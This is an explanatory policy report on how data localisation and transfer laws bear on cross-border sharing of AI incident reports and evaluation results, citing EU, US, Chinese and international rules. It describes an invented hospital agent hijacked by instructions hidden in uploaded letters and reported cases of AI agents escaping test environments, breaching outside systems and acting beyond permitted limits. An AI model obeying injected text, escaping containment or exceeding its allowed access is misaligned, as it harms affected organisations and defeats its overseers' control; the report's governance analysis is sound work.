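# Data localisation laws and the cross-border sharing of AI incident reports and evaluation results

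## What data localisation laws restrict, and what an AI safety record contains

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country. A transfer restriction is a legal condition or ban on sending data abroad, whether or not a copy must stay in the country. Governments have increasingly adopted both since the 2010s, and economists and lawyers have studied how they affect trade. Governments and AI companies have also begun to share reports of AI systems that went wrong and results of tests on AI models across borders. Whether the findings about trade apply to these records depends on what the laws restrict and what the records contain.

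Data localisation has no generally accepted definition. Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) collected several in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The legal scholars Chander and Lê count any measure that specifically hampers transfers, including a tax on exporting data. Del Giovane and colleagues count only laws that explicitly require storage or processing within the country, so they don't have to guess how other rules affect where servers are located. The narrow definition also suits safety records, because it separates storage requirements from bans on transfer. A law may require a hospital to keep its files in the country but still let it email copies to a foreign analyst. The analyst is blocked only if a law forbids sending the copies, which it can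 do without any rule about storage.

### How strict the laws are

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO), explains the OECD's two scales, one for each kind of rule.

The scale for transfers starts with countries that have no rules on them, usually because they have no privacy law. Myanmar was one of these countries at the end of 2025, according to the OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*, a review of law in Southeast Asia. Data can leave such a country freely, but firms elsewhere may hesitate to send any in. Under "open safeguards", the sender judges whether the destination protects the data well enough. Since June 2025, for example, a company in Malaysia may send personal data abroad if it decides that the destination protects the data about as well as Malaysian law does.

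Under "pre-authorised safeguards", a public authority makes that judgement in advance. Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 lets a committee declare a foreign country's protection adequate. Without such a declaration, the sender must use an approved tool, such as standard contract clauses, a certification or a binding agreement between Thai and foreign government agencies. Stricter laws require officials to decide case by case. Viet Nam's Data Law, in force since July 2025, defines "core" data broadly and requires anyone who wants to send it abroad to file an impact assessment and then get a ministry's approval.

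A single country can apply several of these regimes at once, with tighter rules for health data than for machine maintenance data. Most regimes also have exceptions, such as those for transfers in the public interest or for legal claims. These exceptions are legal gateways, meaning provisions that permit a disclosure abroad that the law would otherwise bar.

The localisation scale instead measures how strictly a law requires data to be kept in the country. The mildest laws require only a local copy and let data flow freely. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, for example, a firm may store its accounting records abroad as long as a copy stays in the United Kingdom. Stricter laws require local storage but specify when data may leave. Australia's law on electronic health records is of this kind, and it is closely relevant to AI incidents because it in effect divides a record by its contents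 and lets one part leave. Records in the national health-record system must stay in Australia, but the system's operator may take them overseas if they contain no personal information and nothing that identifies a person or an organisation.

The strictest laws require local storage and either ban transfer or allow only exceptions that officials grant case by case. OECD/WTO give Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 as an example and describe it as covering all data. The OECD review of Southeast Asia lists it as a public-sector measure, which is much narrower, and the review's itemised list is the better guide. China's Cybersecurity Law is also in this group. It requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China, and they need a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. Del Giovane and colleagues point out that Chinese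 rules also treat opening or downloading the data from abroad as a transfer. A Chinese operator therefore cannot avoid the assessment by letting a foreign expert log in from abroad to read a file stored in China.

Some governments have dropped the location requirement and kept only a right of access. Denmark did this for company accounts in 2015, and firms may now hold them abroad if Danish authorities can easily access them. The OECD places such rules at zero on the localisation scale.

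The two scales meet at their strictest level, since a complete ban on transfer forces everyone to store data at home. They differ at lower levels, and in the OECD/WTO model a rule requiring a local copy costs far less than a ban. Transfer restrictions mostly protect personal data and tend to apply across the whole economy. Localisation laws tend to single out sectors such as payments, telecommunications, cloud computing and the public sector, and only 14% of them are aimed directly at personal data. A transfer restriction will therefore cover a patient's name wherever an AI system mishandles it, while a localisation law may or may not apply, depending on the kind of institution where the failure happened.

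By early 2023, Del Giovane and colleagues had found 96 localisation measures in 40 countries, more than half of them introduced since 2015. Over two thirds took the strictest form, but the share was nine in ten outside the OECD and one in three inside it. OECD governments exchanging AI reports would therefore probably face conditions on transfer more often than outright bans. That would change if large countries outside the OECD joined the exchange.

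### Why governments restrict data

OECD/WTO group the motives for data localisation into five categories. Privacy gets most of the attention. Governments want data about their residents to stay protected after it leaves the country. Regulators want access to accounts, bank records and telephone records for audits and investigations. For national security, governments keep sensitive data away from foreign powers or make sure their own security services can read it. Digital security is a separate motive, based on the argument that data and critical systems are safest on domestic machines. The last motive is industrial policy, the hope that a store of local data will help local companies grow.

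A government's stated reason for localisation may not be its real one. Del Giovane and colleagues mention governments that cite cybersecurity while pursuing a protectionist industrial policy. In a survey of businesses by the OECD and the WTO, more than 70% of respondents saw no link, or were unsure of one, between localisation and aims such as privacy, data security or domestic innovation. Businesses are not neutral on this question, because they pay for the extra servers.

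A government's motive for localising data affects whether it could let safety records leave the country. A tax office that wants to inspect a firm's books needs only a copy in the country, and loses nothing if someone abroad reads another copy. But keeping a local copy does not address a security service's fear that foreigners will read the data.

### What counts as a safety record

A safety record is an incident report, a near-miss report or an evaluation result. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or behaved in a seriously unintended way. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, together with the material needed to interpret it. A pool is a collection of safety records that several countries or companies combine so that members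 can study them jointly.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers both harm and near misses. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard" (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Two countries could therefore each send all their "incidents" to a shared pool but send different kinds of event.

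### A hospital's incident report

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Germany books appointments with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. A German software firm built the agent on a language model from an American frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The agent starts attaching patients' files to other people's appointment letters. Technicians trace the fault to a recent update of the model, which made the agent obey instructions hidden in the referral letters that patients upload. One letter contained such an instruction. The firm restores the previous version of the model and removes the agent's ability to attach files.

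The OECD framework and a draft European form show what a report of this event might contain. In the OECD framework, Perset and colleagues list 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version and the steps to reproduce the event are optional. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), covers chronology and cause in more detail. It has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the manufacturer realised it had to report, as well as for the software version, the number of users affected, the root cause and the corrective action.

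No single party in the invented case could fill in all of this alone. The hospital has the logs, the German firm knows the agent's permissions, and the American developer knows what the update changed. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread along the supply chain like this. Some information may therefore have to cross the Atlantic just to complete the report, before anyone considers pooling it.

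### An evaluator's test result

The other invented record comes from a British government institute. The same American developer gives the institute early access to its next model, and the institute tests whether the model can break into practice computer networks. The model completes 83 of 100 tasks.

That number means little by itself. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), uses the same figure to explain why. If the evaluator repeated the test with 100 similar questions, the score could plausibly fall anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival model with 87 successes might be no better. Readers also need to know which prompts and tools the evaluator used to draw out the capability, and how many attempts it made, because these can decide the result. A model that fails when someone asks once may succeed when a persistent user rephrases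 the request hundreds of times. Finally, readers need the model's version and settings, without which no one can repeat the test.

Yet ISED advises evaluators to hold some of this back from the public. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks can contain instructions for them, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. Developers also train models on text from the internet, so published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. ISED recommends giving the least detail to the public, more to trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to the developer.

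OECD/WTO stress that many people can use the same data at once without using it up. This holds for the data trade economists usually have in mind, such as a customer list, but a test question can lose its value as a measurement if copies spread too widely.

### One record, several kinds of data

Each field in the two invented records belongs to one or more of four kinds: personal, commercially secret, security-sensitive or harmless.

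| Field | Content in the invented case | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital report** | | |
| Time | Start, discovery and end of the fault | Harmless, unless it helps someone to pick out a patient |
| Model version | The update that brought the fault | Harmless if the version is public |
| Description | Account of what the agent did | Harmless once it contains no names |
| Logs | The agent's actions, with names and diagnoses | Personal |
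| Security flaw | Wording that makes the agent obey a letter | Security-sensitive until users have the repair |
| Cause | Changes in the model; the agent's excessive permissions | Partly commercially secret |
| Remedy | Older version, no power to attach files | Harmless |
| **Evaluation result** | | |
| Score | 83 of 100, with the range of uncertainty | Mostly harmless; commercially secret before release |
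| Test questions | Break-in tasks and their solutions | Security-sensitive |
| Transcripts | The model's words and actions at each step | Security-sensitive, partly commercially secret |
| Method of drawing out the capability | Prompts, tools, number of attempts | Security-sensitive |
| Model access details | Unreleased version, settings, terms of access | Commercially secret |

An item's label can change with time or with the information around it. A security flaw is dangerous to publish when the incident happens, but of little use to an attacker once every customer has the fix. A date is harmless alone, but can identify a patient when combined with the name of a small clinic and a rare illness. The Commission's draft form has fields for the name, email address, telephone number and street address of the person who first reported the event, so a report can contain personal data even when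 the incident involved none. Those details are easy to remove, and an analyst abroad would rarely need them.

De-identification means removing the details that identify the people or organisations in a record. It would work fairly well for the hospital report, because a clinic in France with the same agent could protect itself if it knew the version, the cause and the remedy, without any patient's name. But an investigator who doubted the stated cause would still want the logs.

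A record can still face restrictions on crossing borders after names are removed. López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025), in *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, identified 124 measures on data that does not concern an identifiable person, and judged over half of them likely to hinder trade. Some of the 124 promote or require sharing, so not all are barriers, but the total shows that governments regulate much more than privacy. Perset and colleagues expect their framework to help countries share incident information "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws", a phrase that covers every kind of data in the table except harmless data.

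An evaluation result is harder to separate into parts that can be shared and parts that cannot. It contains little personal data, so de-identification barely changes it. Removing the security-sensitive and commercially secret fields leaves only a score that a foreign institute can neither check nor compare with its own.

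## Where AI incident reports and evaluation results go today

Several governments require companies to report AI failures, and several groups of governments have promised to share what they learn. Each reporting duty applies only within the jurisdiction that imposed it, and the promises to share are voluntary. A report can therefore reach a domestic authority within days even if there is no official channel for sharing it abroad.

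### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, lending and policing as well as AI inside medical devices. Providers must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, a national product-safety regulator, in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

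Under the EU AI Act, the provider must report an incident immediately, and at the latest 15 days after becoming aware of it, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Shorter deadlines apply to deaths and the most serious disruptions. If the provider cannot tell where the incident happened, it files the report where the organisation using the system is based. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

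The warning system is not running yet, because in July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and postpones its high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, puts the delay at 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 12 months for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The incident at the German hospital in the invented case would therefore not have to be reported under Article 73 before December 2027, and after that only if the hospital's booking agent counted as high-risk, which is doubtful.

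The other duty already applies. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for these developers, does. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the limits as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for providing incomplete information or none.

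### Reporting duties in the United States and China

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI system has broken out of its controls (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

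The statute's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

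New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta find that both laws define incidents essentially as California does, so New York and Illinois will mostly receive reports of the same few events sooner.

The frontier developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, which was supposed to fill in a practice form, had instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House responded in October 2026, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later the administration put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process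 for these disclosures. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

The agencies' document is more precise than the task force's demand. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not this harms outsiders. A control near miss is an event that fell short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that an adversary directs, for example through instructions hidden in a document, do not count as control incidents. The hospital's failure would therefore fall outside the definition, although the task force's broader category of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks might include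 it.

China's main reporting duty comes from cybersecurity law. Under its measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report incidents above a set severity within one hour, and most other network operators within four. Separate 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. An AI failure that neither damages a network or its data nor produces illegal content seems to fall outside both sets of rules.

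| Rule | Applies from | Who reports to whom | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) | Provider of a high-risk system to a national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure |
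| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Serious incident, as above | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for most serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
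| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Beginning of 2027 | Frontier developer to the state | Essentially California's | 72 hours |
| White House task force | Announced October 2026; process in design | AI developer to federal officials | Incidents involving the developer's models | "Immediately" |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | October 2026 | AI developer to the three agencies | Control incidents and near misses in training and testing | Voluntary |
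| China, cybersecurity incident measures | November 2025 | Network operator to Chinese regulators or police | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |

None of these rules obliges the authority that receives a report to send it to another country. The EU comes closest, because its members share a regulator. Under Article 73, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report and must also notify the Commission immediately, so a report from Germany will reach Brussels. The Act imposes no duty to share reports outside the Union, and its confidentiality article sets the terms on which authorities may do so. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature and governor, to state agencies and to the federal government, but does not list foreign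 governments. From 2027 the state must also publish an anonymised annual summary, which anyone abroad can read but which will contain only aggregated information.

Evaluation results follow different routes. Before putting a model on the market, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, including test results. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Government institutes also test models under agreements with developers, as the British institute does in the invented case, but they have no comparable duty to tell other governments what they find.

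### International channels

The OECD runs the most visible international collection of AI incidents. Its monitor gathers events from news coverage, and AI writes the summaries. Because the monitor holds only what journalists have already published, it needs no legal gateway, but it also contains no logs, causes or remedies that a company has kept to itself. It can also count one event twice. Two of its entries, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) from 21 July and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) from 25 July, cover the same breach.

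The OECD's common reporting framework could give countries the same 29-field form, but it does not oblige anyone to fill in the form or send it anywhere. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU wants its own incident reporting to align with the OECD's monitor. That alignment would make it easier to exchange reports later.

The main body for evaluation results is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

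The network has mostly shared methods. Its first guidance document, completed around a meeting in Seoul in 2026, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full capability, keeping logs and making results comparable. Comparability matters for any future pool of results because institutes that test differently can get different scores for the same model.

The network's joint tests were meant to find such differences. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so each institute could run it itself and compare scores without passing on a developer's secrets. The test provides little evidence about whether institutes could do the same with an unreleased model. A third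 exercise, in 2025, tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

Governments made three attempts to go further between September and November 2026. The first was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a 21 September statement by leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The leaders ask governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and to make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The statement does not define a serious incident or name a body to receive the reports.

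Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents on 28 October, at a virtual meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on the information to record, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange it. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that Wong wanted the trial to reveal practical difficulties before anyone considered a wider framework. He modelled it on aviation, because airlines and regulators study near misses as well as accidents.

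The proposal would add reports from users, whom the laws in the table mostly leave out. Wong observed that knowledge about frontier model safety comes from the developers, but that businesses, governments and other users also encounter serious failures and near misses that no law requires them to report. In the invented case, the hospital and the German software firm could report directly to such a pilot without waiting for the American developer.

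Participation in the pilot would be voluntary, and exchanges would respect "legitimate security and commercial sensitivities" (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). That condition lets each country decide what to withhold. After the meeting, Finland and Norway announced expert-level talks among interested countries, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

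The third attempt, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), came on 9 November. Its signatories are the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

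The signatories made a fairly firm promise to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared repository that the public can use. They added that this "could encompass" protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The text gives no date, names no operator and does not define "non-sensitive".

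The repository's contents would depend on how that word is read. On a narrow reading, the repository would hold little more than scores, like the British institute's 83 out of 100. The reference to red-teaming protocols suggests a broader reading, but that would be hard to reconcile with ISED's advice on what to keep from the public. Since the repository is to be public, it cannot hold material that governments would show only to one another.

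The wording on incidents is weaker. The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alert systems essential and say these should build on existing arrangements, such as those for cybersecurity. But they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents and other signs that serious harm may follow. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help, but no signatory is required to send alerts.

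The memberships of these groups overlap little. Going by the lists above, Canada is the only government that belongs to NAAIMES and signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, belongs only to NAAIMES, and China has joined none of the three. For now, an American incident report would reach a shared pool only if a company sent it or the US government made a separate arrangement.

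### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This incident is the best-documented test so far of how the reporting rules work.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The OECD monitor's later entry adds that OpenAI had missed the breach for days and that the FBI became involved. Outsiders initially depended on OpenAI for almost all other information about the incident, as the European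 DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI later published a technical report and let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate, though no law required it to do either.

California received no mandatory report. Its officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI. The likely reason is SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The parts that cover stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The part on deception requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to show from one break-in. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

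OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that this breach was reportable, because it did not obviously cause any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

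It is also unclear which models the duty covers. The Next Web notes that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, but OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to a research model it had never released. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in Europe. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers go further and argue that the Act's research exemption excludes testing entirely. If they are right, the duty would not apply during testing, when several of the known breakouts happened.

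The notification did not give the AI Office enough information. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, had handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin. In November, four months after the breach, the Commission, the regulator with the strongest powers, was still asking the two companies how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

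Less dramatic incidents may not have reached the European Commission. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed nothing on two episodes. In one, according to independent researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. In the other, its agents exchanged messages on a dormant German-language website. The Next Web, however, understood the Commission's spokesman to have confirmed that OpenAI did report the website episode. Both outlets relied on the same Commission warning that reporting is "not just a tick-box", so one of them probably misread it. Outsiders discovered both episodes, whether or not OpenAI reported the second.

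Other countries could read Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's report, METR's findings and the OECD's entries, which were all public. No rule in the table required OpenAI, California or the AI Office to send those countries anything more.

In a later incident, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. By their account, the company's choice caused the delay, and no transfer restriction played a part.

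### What the reporting rules miss

GovAI concludes from these cases that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies breached in the incidents, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. This doesn't show that regulators received no reports, because such reports are usually confidential. But California's answer on Hugging Face and the missing report on RubyGems suggest that regulators, too, lacked formal reports.

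The brief traces the problem to what the rules cover and to what happens after a report arrives. It recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and a developer's own use of a model. The European rules do not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends both, with investigations reserved for sufficiently serious events. It also calls for developers to preserve specified data and to make it easier to trace an agent to its owner. Easier tracing would haveshown Hugging Face who had attacked it, which it did not know for five days. To encourage candour, GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which shield companies that report early from some of the consequences.

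Developers publish some incident reports themselves. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act in unintended ways, and published six reports of such cases, according to AsiaOne. These reports can cross borders freely because they are public, but OpenAI decides what goes into them.

GovAI's seven recommendations would give regulators in California or Brussels many more and better records, but none provides for those regulators to share records with each other.

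## Three views of what these laws will do to AI safety reporting

Regulators have exchanged too few AI safety records across borders for anyone to measure yet how data laws affect these exchanges. Writers on the subject therefore reason from other fields, and they take three views. On the fragmentation view, data localisation and transfer restrictions will split safety records by country, as they have split trade. On the pooling view, countries can combine their records despite these laws, as they already do with aviation incidents. On the selective view, some records are too dangerous or too private to send abroad, so some restriction is right.

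Few people who hold these views discuss AI safety records and data laws together. Economists write about commercial data, advocates of incident reporting write mostly about how to get people to report, and evaluators write about what to keep secret regardless of what the law requires. Each view therefore rests partly on inference from arguments about other subjects.

### The fragmentation view

The economic argument starts from the cost of barriers. According to a joint study by the OECD and WTO, cross-border data flows support research on global challenges as well as supply chains and small exporters. The American think tank ITIF reports that, in the study's model, a worldwide ban on transfers would lower global GDP by about 4.5%. That estimate concerns trade, but applying it to safety records is a plausible inference. Someone comparing AI failures in ten countries needs permission to move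 the data, and perhaps a lawyer to confirm it, just as a company comparing sales in those countries does.

Cybersecurity is closer to AI safety than trade is, because defenders also learn from each other's failures. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, argue that localisation "systematically disrupts information sharing" among defenders. They reason that if only the EU bans transfers, a company can still bring all its security data together in the EU, but if India bans them too, no single place can lawfully hold both European and Indian data. A pool of AI incident reports with logs attached would face the same problem. However, they assume outright bans on transfer and do not estimate how much sharing such bans prevent.

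Companies may also store data locally even when they could lawfully send it abroad. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo quote ITIF analysts Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli, who argue that some rules make transfers "so complicated, costly, and uncertain" that firms facing large fines keep the data local. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) gives the example of Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority fined €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without sufficient safeguards. The post argues that companies are now setting up separate regional data systems to avoid the risk of such fines, but it doesn't show how many have done so. In the invented hospital case, the German software firm might likewise refuse to send its logs to the American developer, even if a legal exception allowed it.

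*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closer to addressing the question than the trade and cybersecurity studies do. It finds little outside assessment of Chinese frontier models and reports no known case in which outsiders tested one before release. Among the obstacles to auditing worldwide, it lists legal barriers that may keep foreign auditors away from domestic systems. China's rule that accessing data from abroad counts as a transfer could be one of these barriers. But the paper also mentions language, culture and geopolitical sensitivities, any of which could keep auditors out even without data laws.

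### The pooling view

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued for his aviation-style reporting pilot by saying that the lessons of a serious AI failure should not stay within one country or company. According to AsiaOne, he also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions take the lead and build on existing efforts. Under that plan, other countries could go ahead even if one large country had a strict localisation law.

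Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Wong's government, had made a related argument in September, at a forum run by a body that promotes Singapore-China ties. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as saying that countries need not regulate AI in the same way, but that they need common ground on "a few practical things", including incident reporting, and communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense". Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, has called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now.

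Neither AsiaOne nor EconoTimes reports that Wong discussed data laws. The claim that a pool can succeed despite them is an inference from his comparison with aviation, where countries with very different laws exchange reports.

Scholars of incident reporting describe in more detail how a pool would work. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU AI Act's incident reporting by borrowing two principles from aviation, which are to keep reports separate from questions of liability and to let independent authorities investigate. Researchers also study reporting systems in nuclear power as models for AI accidents and near misses, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) adds a rule from EU financial regulation, under which officials count related incidents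 with the same root cause together when judging how serious they are. This rule helps explain why pooling matters, because related incidents may occur in different countries. If a German hospital and a French clinic each send one patient's file to the wrong address, neither event looks serious until someone traces both to the same model update.

*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) argues for a global database of AI incidents in finance. It cites medicine and aviation as evidence that people report more readily when the system protects personal details and business secrets. If that is right, a pool would have to remove names anyway to encourage reporting, and this would remove much of what privacy laws restrict. This is probably the best argument for the pooling view, though the paper does not make it. The paper's aviation example, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is an American scheme,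 so although it shows that pilots will report, it doesn't show that their reports can cross borders.

Some laws already provide for cross-border exchange. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, lets national incident-response teams send information to their counterparts outside the EU. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo point out that this may include personal data, as long as the transfer complies with EU data protection law. The usual transfer restrictions therefore still apply, so the directive may allow less sharing than it appears to.

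### The selective view

Governments and evaluators have their own reasons to withhold records. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers whether information held by the British and American AI safety institutes belongs to a company, and whether a leak would help someone build a more capable system or misuse an existing one. Definitions of an AI incident raise neither problem, so the institutes should share them. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers could reveal weaknesses that help thieves steal a model, and test results on unreleased models could help competitors. Thurnherr would withhold both from the international network of institutes for now, although the network might still receive less detailed incident reports and trusted allies might receive more.

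Thurnherr also worries that sharing too much would reduce the supply of records. An institute that cannot compel a company to provide access to its models depends on the company's goodwill. A developer that saw its secrets circulate among ten governments might stop cooperating, and the institute would then have less to share.

Sharing test methods carries a similar danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that techniques for drawing out a model's full capability can directly improve a rival's system, and that joint work on cyberattack tests may expose other sensitive information. In the invented evaluation, a rival would learn little from the British institute's score of 83, but the institute's prompts and tools might help the rival's own model reach that score. The paper also says that shared methods would let countries build on each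 other's results, and it mentions early prototypes that let outsiders run a test without seeing the test data.

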